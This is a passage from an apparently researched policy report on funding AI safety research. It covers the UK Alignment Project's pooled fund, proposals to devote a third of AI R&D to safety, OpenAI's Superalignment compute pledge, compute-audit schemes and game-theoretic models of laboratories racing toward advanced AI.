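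The ministry also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But by August, UK AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This is a weakness for research that takes years, because a team that hires two people with a £450,000 grant will soon need more money and can't plan around a fund that may not reopen.

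### What a pooled fund solves

In the two-country example at the start, neither country would pay $10 billion alone for a project that saved each of them $8 billion. If they split the cost, each pays $5 billion and gains $3 billion. But each would still prefer that the other pay the full cost. A pool gives both a reason to contribute if the project goes ahead only when both pay, because a country that refuses then gains nothing instead of $3 billion.

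The Alignment Project doesn't appear to set such a condition. It started with the money it had, and OpenAI joined months later, though it could have waited for the results instead. The fund's main advantage is that donors don't have to run a grant program themselves. OpenAI did not have to advertise for proposals, find reviewers or manage grants because UK AISI had already done this, so the extra money paid for more of the projects that had passed review. A small foundation can support alignment research in the same way without hiring experts. Donors can also see who else has joined, which may encourage them to give.

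Joining the fund is voluntary, however. Seven of the network's ten members have no public body among the listed partners, and neither Google nor Meta is on the list. If the researchers publish their results, these governments and companies can use the work for free. They aren't necessarily free riding, since Google DeepMind does its own safety research and some of the governments fund national programmes, but the fund gives them no new reason to pay.

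The fund is also small. Its £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies spending of about $8.7 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of the whole fund in a day and a half, and of its own gift in less than eight hours. Its spending has risen since then.

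The comparison makes the fund look a little worse than it is, because developers spend much of their budgets on computing power, while the grants cover subjects such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where a team may need salaries more than chips. But if one of these teams finds a promising method, someone will have to test it on a large model, probably with a company's help.

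### Can the companies steer the research?

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that its gift does not influence how the project selects proposals. UK AISI makes the grants through its existing process, and a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's money. This protects researchers from a funder's influence much better than taking money directly from a company does.

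OpenAI could still have some influence, because the fund may want it to give again and staff can guess which findings would make that less likely. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, as a member of the project's expert advisory board. Nobody has shown that this connection affected a grant, and some overlap is hard to avoid because few people understand the subject well enough to advise on it. The project could address most of the concern by publishing who reviewed which proposals and who stepped aside.

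Dependence on companies for computing power and models may matter more than the cash. Adan and colleagues examined programmes through which technology companies give researchers credits or access. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and the commercial ones published no rules on what researchers could say. A researcher whose next experiment needs free access to a company's model has a reason to be careful about criticising it. The theoretical work in the project's portfolio is less exposed to this pressure because much of it doesn't need the newest models.

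Funders can also influence research through the choice of subject, without interfering with any grant. Alignment research can make a product easier to sell as well as safer, as RLHF did. When the project launched, the UK government presented alignment as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption. Companies have less reason to pay for work that could only cost them money, such as investigating accidents or checking whether they keep their promises. A government that wants such work should fund it through taxes or a fee on all developers, so that no company can withdraw its support after a bad result.

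### What China's absence costs and protects

China belongs to neither body. The network can still test Chinese models, since developers such as Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, but it has no Chinese institute that would accept the results. Because its engineers had seen the evidence, Singapore accepted that its first score in the pilot was wrong. If CAISI reported that a Chinese model had failed a safety test, Beijing could dismiss the finding as political, and the two sides would have no habit of tracing such disagreements to their cause.

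China's absence from the network offers limited protection, because Chinese engineers can download Inspect, Moonshot and the network's guide, and can read whatever the Alignment Project's researchers publish. It protects private material such as France's cybersecurity test and lets members exchange code and records freely. It probably also helps to keep the United States in the network, since an administration that hesitated to let the UK see new models would be unlikely to support an institution that included China.

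The United States and China could repeat the pilot without admitting China to any group. The pilot used three public tests and a model that anyone could download, so the teams risked revealing almost no secrets. Repeating it wouldn't by itself make any AI system safer, but it would show whether American and Chinese engineers can get the same results when they test the same model. They would need to do that before either government could rely on the other's tests.

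### A joint laboratory and the warning from ITER

Some proposals go well beyond grants and joint tests. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together in a public-private partnership. Others want an AI counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, though RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different versions of the idea. A shared laboratory could test safety methods on its own large models, which the Alignment Project can't do. It could also make AI more capable. Its members would have to agree on where to build it, who may use it and who owns the results.

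ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slow jointly funded research can be. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and hoped to start it up in about ten years. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will not run on its full fusion fuel until 2039. The members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, so that each country's industry learns how to make them. Large components from different continents therefore have to fit together exactly, and some did not. A late or faulty part from one member can delay the whole project.

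An AI laboratory would avoid some of these problems because it could buy standard chips and fill a data centre with them in a year or two. ITER has had one real success in keeping American, Russian and Chinese engineers working on the project through the war in Ukraine and several trade disputes. But fusion researchers can wait, because the physics will be the same in 2039. An AI laboratory that spent even three years negotiating its budget and choosing a site would open with a plan for studying models that nobody used any more. By comparison, the Alignment Project awarded its first 60 grants less than seven months after its launch.

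## The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

Since 2023, some of the best-known AI scientists have urged developers and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. A third of that is $3.2 billion, about 90 times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million fund.

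### Where the third comes from

In October 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and continental Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints their joint statement in English and Chinese. The scientists asked leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" to AI safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

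The Chinese version is a little stricter because it specifies safety research. The English version has only "AI safety", which a company might stretch to cover the filters on a finished product.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made nearly the same request in the same month, and the journal Science published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors, four of them at Chinese universities, asked major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. Their list of research problems includes interpretability, robustness, bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse.

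They argued for spending more because the possible harm is very large and only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that making models bigger doesn't by itself solve safety problems, so researchers have to work on them directly. Since few people had tried, more work might bring progress.

None of these reasons justifies a third in particular, and neither text includes a calculation of the figure or an explanation of why a quarter would be too little or a half too much. Bengio and colleagues called a third "comparable" to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, but if the other two-thirds all went to capability research, safety would get only half as much. A round number is fine in an appeal, but a government that wanted to write it into law would need an estimate of what the extra money would buy.

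The scientists repeated the request for a third of AI research budgets at their second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024. In Venice that September, they dropped the number and asked for international funds for safety and verification research, with the funds growing to a significant fraction of the world's AI R&D spending. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements as a source for policy. His claim was about the statements in general, so even if true, it isn't evidence that any government adopted the one-third figure.

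### What developers and governments spend

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week had gone to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July.

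Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Both points suggest that 6% understates its safety effort. But one week is a short sample, and a single large training run could change the share substantially. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would help.

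The percentage also depends on whether it is measured against research computing or all computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took up at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing. If roughly 70% of the company's computing went to research, 6% of research computing would be about 4% of the total.

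Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so nobody outside the company knows what share of the money safety gets. Anthropic did tell investors in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. If safety received 6% of R&D money, the same as its share of research computing, it would have received about $580 million in the first half of 2026. The true sum is probably higher, because safety work uses relatively more people. Other developers could publish the same measurements, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method, so the figures might not be comparable.

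Public and charitable funders have announced smaller sums. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, planned about $40 million in grants for technical safety research over five months in early 2025. These sums pay for different things, including government testing, and they show only the order of magnitude. ETO's count of publications gives a rough idea of China's effort, though not of its spending. Chinese organisations appeared on less than half as many safety articles as American ones.

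### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, before the Ditchley meeting, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over four years. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper on human feedback.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never used close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune lists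 several more researchers who left that summer, including co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to this team. If the pledge covered all safety work, the team's share of computing power isn't enough to show whether OpenAI kept it. Outsiders would also need to know what else OpenAI counted as safety and how much computing power each project got.

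The pledge was also ambiguous. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The first is four times the second, and both become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the total grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year, all secured by the time of the pledge, and the total then doubled every year.

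| Year | Total computing power | Share if the pledge meant 20 units a year | Share if it meant 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, safety would get 5.3% of the total under the generous reading and 1.3% under the less generous one. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise under the less generous reading and still spent almost 99% of its computing power on other things. The reported 1% to 2% still falls short, because the team lasted less than a year and, in this example, at least 5% was due in the first year.

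The one-third proposal avoids only part of this problem. Safety spending would grow with the R&D budget, but the scientists didn't specify who would do the counting.

### One laboratory with three safety shares

A hypothetical laboratory has $4 billion of computing power for research and 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each. It employs 200 people on safety and gives each of them $1 million of computing power.

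| Measure | Whole laboratory | Safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Computing power | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | 5% |
| Money (salaries and computing) | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | 8% |

All three percentages are correct. The company's recruiters can advertise 20% while its critics quote 5%, and neither is lying.

The choice of measure also changes what a rule requires. If the law required a third of staff to work on safety, the laboratory could move 133 people into safety and give them the same modest computing power as its existing safety researchers. Safety would then get $667 million, or 13% of the money. If the law required a third of the money, the laboratory would have to spend another $1.27 billion on safety. It couldn't spend that much through hiring, because at these salaries it would have to add more safety researchers than it now has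 researchers of any kind. It could instead keep the same staff and raise safety's share of the computing power from 5% to 37%. Each safety researcher would then have $7.3 million of computing power, more than twice as much as a capability researcher, whether or not the work needed it.

For a company whose main research cost is chips, a third of money and a third of computing power are nearly the same target. A third of staff is the easiest target to meet. The share of staff is probably the least informative measure for work that needs experiments on large models, though it may be the most informative for theory.

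### Work that serves both aims

Relabelling is a bigger problem than the choice of unit. Suppose a laboratory spends 6% of its research computing on work that only improves safety, 64% on work that only improves capability, and 30% on work that does both, such as training on human preferences. Its safety share is 6% if the mixed work is excluded and 36% if it is included. If a law required a third but let companies count mixed work as safety, this laboratory could comply without changing its research.

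Bengio and colleagues' list invites generous counting, since it includes robustness and interpretability. Anthropic's rule is tighter, because it treats evenly mixed work as capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and put any computing with a positive effect on capability in the capability column, even if it also helps safety. They would have each company do the following:

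1. Log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the time and the data or code involved.
2. Sort the jobs into capability and other work, using AI for part of the sorting and people for the rest.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability side.
4. Let an outside auditor check the result.

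In their example of a company under no restrictions, capability research uses 64% of all computing power and other research uses 4%. Other research therefore gets about 6% of research computing, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. Most of the remaining 32% of computing power serves customers, runs filters against misuse or sits idle.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of the audit could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That is tolerable for a limit on capability research, which would cut capability's share of computing from 64% to perhaps 20%. But if the error is in percentage points of total computing, it is larger than the 4% that goes to other research. So the audit could be accurate enough to enforce a ceiling on capability work but far too rough to enforce a small minimum for safety.

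Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact. They would rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work pass as something else, and they note that the only fully robust rule is to count everything a company does as capability. This approach makes sense for slowing AI down but is less suitable for rewarding safety work, because a method that made models much safer and slightly more capable would earn a company no credit. A company trying to meet its quota would have a reason to drop that method for a less useful one that was more purely about safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika's older suggestion, to judge work by whether it improves safety relative to capability, would avoid this problem, but an auditor can't determine that from a log of jobs.

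### Could anyone spend a third well?

A fixed share of a fast-growing budget soon becomes a large sum. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If a safety budget grew at that rate while the number of trained safety researchers grew by 30%, each researcher would have about three times as much to spend after one year. Some could use the extra money, but others would have to invent projects to meet the quota.

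Automation may ease the shortage. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and Anthropic's 12% figure shows that AI-run research at that company already leans more towards safety than its research as a whole. If this continues, safety teams could use computing power to get more work done without waiting for universities to train more people. They would still need people or AI systems they trusted to check the results, though joint tests by the AI safety institutes found that AI judges were often too lenient.

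Gan's model puts rough numbers on diminishing returns. He assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. With $s$ as the safety share of all computing power, and 5% as the starting point, the rate of learning relative to the start is

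$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate of learning by about a fifth. Raising it to a third, nearly seven times the starting share, raises the rate by about 80%. The square root is an assumption, and it could be badly wrong if safety research needs one expensive breakthrough. But the scientists at Ditchley would have needed some curve of this kind to justify a particular number.

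The model also suggests that the share spent on safety should fall over time rather than stay constant. When Gan lets the share vary and takes the extra computing power from customers, the best plan he finds starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety. The share then falls in steps to 5% when models are halfway to their final level of capability, which on his assumptions is about 15 months into an 18-month development period. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. Computing power is also scarcer and models are weaker early on, so customers lose less when the company diverts some of it. A government that negotiated gradual increases to a third over five years would be doing roughly the opposite.

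### Ways to raise spending

The most direct method is a government mandate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one that would require companies to use one percentage of their computing power for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally with open results. Companies could use the rest for capability research. Such a rule binds every company, so a careful one doesn't lose ground to its competitors. But it depends entirely on the definitions and audits that Dean and Larsen find hard to make secure.

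The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait until a company passed a risk threshold. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed the threshold would then get incentives to move resources out of that research and into new applications, or into making automated research safer. No resources would have to move if the danger never appeared. The weakness is timing, since safety research takes a while to produce results and Gan considers the early months the valuable ones.

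Subsidies don't need a company-wide count, because the funder pays for particular projects. Bengio and colleagues mention prizes and advance market commitments, which are government promises to buy a product if it meets a set standard. These would suit a device that proves how a chip has been used, because a buyer can test whether it works. They suit open-ended research less well, because nobody can write the standard before knowing what the answer looks like. A company may also take a grant for work it would have done anyway and spend the money it saves on capability.

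A tax raises money without requiring anyone to judge a company's motives. The economist Charles Jones asked in a 2025 paper whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. At Anthropic's early 2026 spending, a 1% tax on computing costs would raise about $180 million a year from that company, five times the Alignment Project's funding. An independent body could decide how to spend it. But the tax would also apply to safety experiments, and if the government exempted them, people would again argue over what to label as safety research. Gan also cites a 2023 finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the size of the risk.

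Finally, governments can attach conditions to public money. A ministry that gives a laboratory a grant, a contract or time on a public supercomputer could require that a third of the project go to safety and that the team publish the safety results. This is easy to start because it may not require a new law. It would most influence universities and small companies, which depend on public money, and least influence the developers that build the most dangerous systems. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and could turn down most grants with little effect on its finances.

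Publication deserves more weight than these schemes usually give it. The Ditchley scientists wanted advances in safety "shared widely", but they didn't make sharing part of the spending commitment. If five companies each spent a third of their AI research budgets on safety and kept the results secret, they could pay for the same discovery five times. Requiring companies to spend a smaller share but publish their results might improve safety more for everyone, at least for methods that help capability very little.

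### Who should pay

Inside a company, more computing power for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan's starting laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. If it took computing power only from customers, safety would need 25% of the total to reach a third of research computing, leaving 25% for customers. If it took computing power only from capability research, safety would need 18%, and capability research would fall to 37%. On Gan's assumptions, that cut to capability research would lengthen the 18-month development period by about 1.8 months.

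Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens when the period ends. If customers can immediately use all the chips that capability research no longer needs, delay hurts them a lot, and it is better to take the computing power from them now. If they can't, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that a laboratory with most of its chips in research loses little time by giving up a few of them. Based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, capability research would be the better source in either case. The starting risks are one forecasting group's judgement, so the argument supports the direction of the change more than the amounts.

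Requiring every company to spend the same percentage on safety would burden them unequally. A leader with a $9 billion research budget would owe $3 billion, and a follower with $900 million would owe $300 million. If the leader publishes its results, the follower may spend much of its $300 million repeating work it could copy. It might do more good by spending less and adopting the leader's methods properly. But a follower with no obligation could put its whole budget into catching up, which would give the leader a strong reason to oppose the scheme or keep its results secret. Requiring followers to spend a lower share and to use published safeguards seems a reasonable compromise. The same reasoning applies to the United States and China, except that no authority over both countries exists to set the rates.

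States without frontier developers would also suffer from a catastrophe that began elsewhere, so they have reason to contribute. The Ditchley request includes them because it asks government agencies everywhere to match the proportion. A country that spends $150 million a year on AI research would owe $50 million, which is more than the Alignment Project has raised from all its donors. Such countries can pay for mathematics, tests in their own languages and verification tools, none of which requires owning a frontier model. They also have no leading AI company of their own to protect, so both Washington and Beijing might find their results easier to accept. But a research grant can't buy them access to the newest models, as the UK found when Washington told American companies to withhold theirs.

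## A calculated race between three laboratories

A rule that a third of research budgets go to safety would not limit how fast companies develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of such a limit by modeling three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Under the paper's assumptions, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. If all three followed the limit on capability research that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 6%.

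### How the model works

Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, which get 45%, 50% and 5% at the start. Its total computing power, $K$, doubles every six months. The share that goes to capability research, $x$, determines how fast capability, $F$, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

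The factor $\phi(F)$ grows tenfold along the way, because better models help with research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed.

Safety knowledge, $S$, grows by $0.086 \times y(s)$ a month. Here $s$ is the safety share of all computing power, and $y(s)$ is the learning formula from the previous section. Knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs:

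$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of using a model of a given ability, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. A year of safety research at the starting share adds 1.03 to $S$, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A laboratory that slows down has therefore done more safety research by the time it reaches the dangerous stages, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at each stage.

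The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, $H$, and the risk of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Each laboratory tries to maximise

$$U = e^{-H} \times e^{-rT} \times (\Pi p + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe. The second reduces the value of success by $r$ = 0.25% for each month until the laboratory reaches the second milestone at time $T$. The third is the value of what the laboratory then has, which is a business worth $B$ and a chance $p$ of winning the prize $\Pi$. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

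### Why the laboratories race

A laboratory that delays by a month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff through waiting and about 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. It will accept the delay only if its own delay raises everyone's chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Each laboratory causes a third of the danger, so when one laboratory's delay meets that threshold, a delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about 8.25%. If a common rule made all three delay, their odds of winning would not change, and they would accept a month's delay that raised the chance of survival by only 0.25%.

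| Situation | Capability research (% of computing power) | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50 | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33 | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11 | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95 | 15 | 81% |

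The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. Progress continues only because computing power keeps doubling, and by month 69 each laboratory would have almost 2,900 times its starting amount. The version with a maximum delay of 12 months is closer to what governments might negotiate, but its effect is much smaller.

Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less. If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Moving from two laboratories to three raises the risk by 22 percentage points, which fits Habryka's worry that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race.

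### A third of research computing, worked through

Gan also calculates what happens if every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety but may choose how much to spend on capability. The risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Under a common rule that also limits capability research, the same safety share reduces the risk to 4.1%. Without that limit, the laboratories offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because knowing more about safety makes speed less dangerous. This leaves no computing power for customers. But even if they stayed at 50%, the risk would be roughly 46%, so most of the difference comes from the common rule's far lower level of capability research.

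If the computing power for the one-third proposal comes entirely from capability research, safety gets 18.3% of the total and capability keeps 36.7%. The rate of learning, compared with the start, becomes

$$y(0.183) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.183}{0.05}} = 1.46$$

The arrival time follows from the speed of capability research:

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

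With $x$ = 0.367, the square root is 1.168 and the right-hand side is 3.135. So $T$ is about 19.8 months, which gives the 1.8-month delay mentioned in the previous section.

By the end of the period the laboratories have 2.48 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, which cuts the hazard of the last stage by about 60%. The total risk over the period is about 47%, the same as under the common rule with a 12-month limit on delay. Nearly all the improvement comes from the extra learning. If the laboratories instead cut capability research to 25% and did no additional safety work, the risk would still be 66%.

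This result assumes that the laboratories keep capability research at 36.7%. If a government fixed only the safety share, at 18.3% of all computing power, the laboratories would speed up. Gan's results for safety shares of 10% and 25% suggest that the risk would then be between 67.5% and 53.6%.

If the government fixed the ratio of capability to safety research instead, the laboratories could take the computing power from their customers and put two-thirds of it into capability and one-third into safety. By the same formulas, they would finish after 16.4 months with a risk of about 44%. That is both sooner and safer than with no rule, because every increase in capability research would require an increase in safety research. A ratio therefore seems a better rule than a fixed share of all computing power. However, the model exaggerates how easily laboratories could abandon their customers,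 because it leaves out the income from customers during the race, which real companies use to pay for their chips.

### Publishing every capability finding

In the model, one way to reach the speed of the common rule without a limit is for every laboratory to publish all its capability findings immediately. All three would then work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so research would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. A laboratory that did more research would bring everybody closer to the goal and expose everybody to more danger in the same proportion. It would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, as under the common rule.

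That is the opposite of the usual worry about capability spillover, which is that publication speeds up the race. This is partly because Gan averages the laboratories' research, so three laboratories that share everything advance no faster than one that works alone. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating each other's work, so they would have to cut their research further to keep progress that slow.

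He lists three ways in which real releases fall short. A company that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Companies can also still get ahead through the research they keep private. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Partial publication may therefore combine the disadvantages of both systems, since rivals get closer to each other but can still win by pulling ahead. The result is not a reason to withhold safety methods, which add to $S$ instead of $F$. Their effect depends on how the laboratories respond to being safer.

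### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces this. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain an 18-month race, and what would happen if a rule removed the contest. It does not show that competition causes such a race.

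Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Capability research under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Reduction in risk from the rule, in percentage points | 69 | 21 |
| Safety gain from a month's common delay at which racing laboratories stop | 8.3% | 1.7% |
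| Part of the reduction due to removing the contest | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still helps a great deal, but the main reason changes. Laboratories race because they are competing for the prize and because each neglects the danger it creates for the others. The last row averages over the order in which these two causes are removed. The contest for the prize matters more at 75%, and the neglect matters more at 25%. This affects policy because sharing the prize would deal with the contest, while making companies liable for harm would deal with the neglect.

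Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, the model no longer fits its own assumptions, because the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because they don't assume a race at full speed, but someone who accepts them has little reason to trust Gan's numbers.

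The length of the race matters less. If it takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. If it takes less than about 13 months, the model again can't reproduce laboratories that choose 50%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the most advanced system arrives. If that system would itself be the main danger, all these risk estimates are too low.

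### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

Companies could tell each other how far they have got without publishing their findings, for example by reporting test scores for models they haven't released. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) found that sharing this information can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

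The next table applies their formulas to three teams and a maximum ability of 2. The most a team could gain by dropping all precautions therefore equals half of the possible range in ability.

| What the teams know | Risk, enmity 1 | Risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone's ability | 53% | 32% |

When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team chooses just enough safety to keep the second from overtaking it. When enmity is 1, its level of safety equals its lead. A team that leads by 0.2 takes a risk of 80%, and a team that leads by 1 or more takes none. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't adjust its precautions as precisely, and on average takes more.

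Other models contradict this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites work by Emery-Xu and others in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk. The exception is a very competitive race in which a developer can almost guarantee victory by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' model is close to that exception, because the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin. If a small lead only improves a company's chances, as in Gan's model, a leader has less reason to drop its precautions when a rival comes close.

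Because of the same assumption, Armstrong's model and Gan's give different results for full publication. If three teams shared everything and had exactly equal abilities, the lead would be zero, and in Armstrong's model the winner would take no precautions at all, because teams could still pull ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's model the laboratories would slow down, because they would have to publish any further advance and so would gain nothing by cutting safety.

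In both models, a smaller prize lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong's model with a pledge that the winner will give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the teams value those causes as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. In the table, that lowers the risk with public information from 53% to 32%. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's final value, from 50% to 25%, cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a pledge would be hard to enforce, since the winning company might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

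### When safety gets cheaper

The idea that a safety measure encourages people to take more risk, known as risk compensation, has already come up for locks on Pakistani weapons and for more reliable Chinese AI. A race adds another cause, because competitors use the extra safety to go faster.

A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four colleagues models how competition between AI companies can offset safety improvements. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into an interactive web app, explains this with a curve showing the most performance a company can get at each level of safety. Suppose researchers discover and share a cheap way to make AI systems safer, which raises the curve. A company that kept its system's performance the same would now be safer, but it could also give up some of that added safety for a stronger system. If its rivals do so, it has to follow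 or fall behind, and in some cases competition cancels the entire safety improvement.

This doesn't happen if companies have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. They can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so all of it goes into lower risk. Oddly, a small safety advance in the model therefore helps most when companies are reckless, because companies that have been holding back for the sake of safety may speed up. An advance in the model can even make the world less safe, but Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary conditions highly unlikely in practice.

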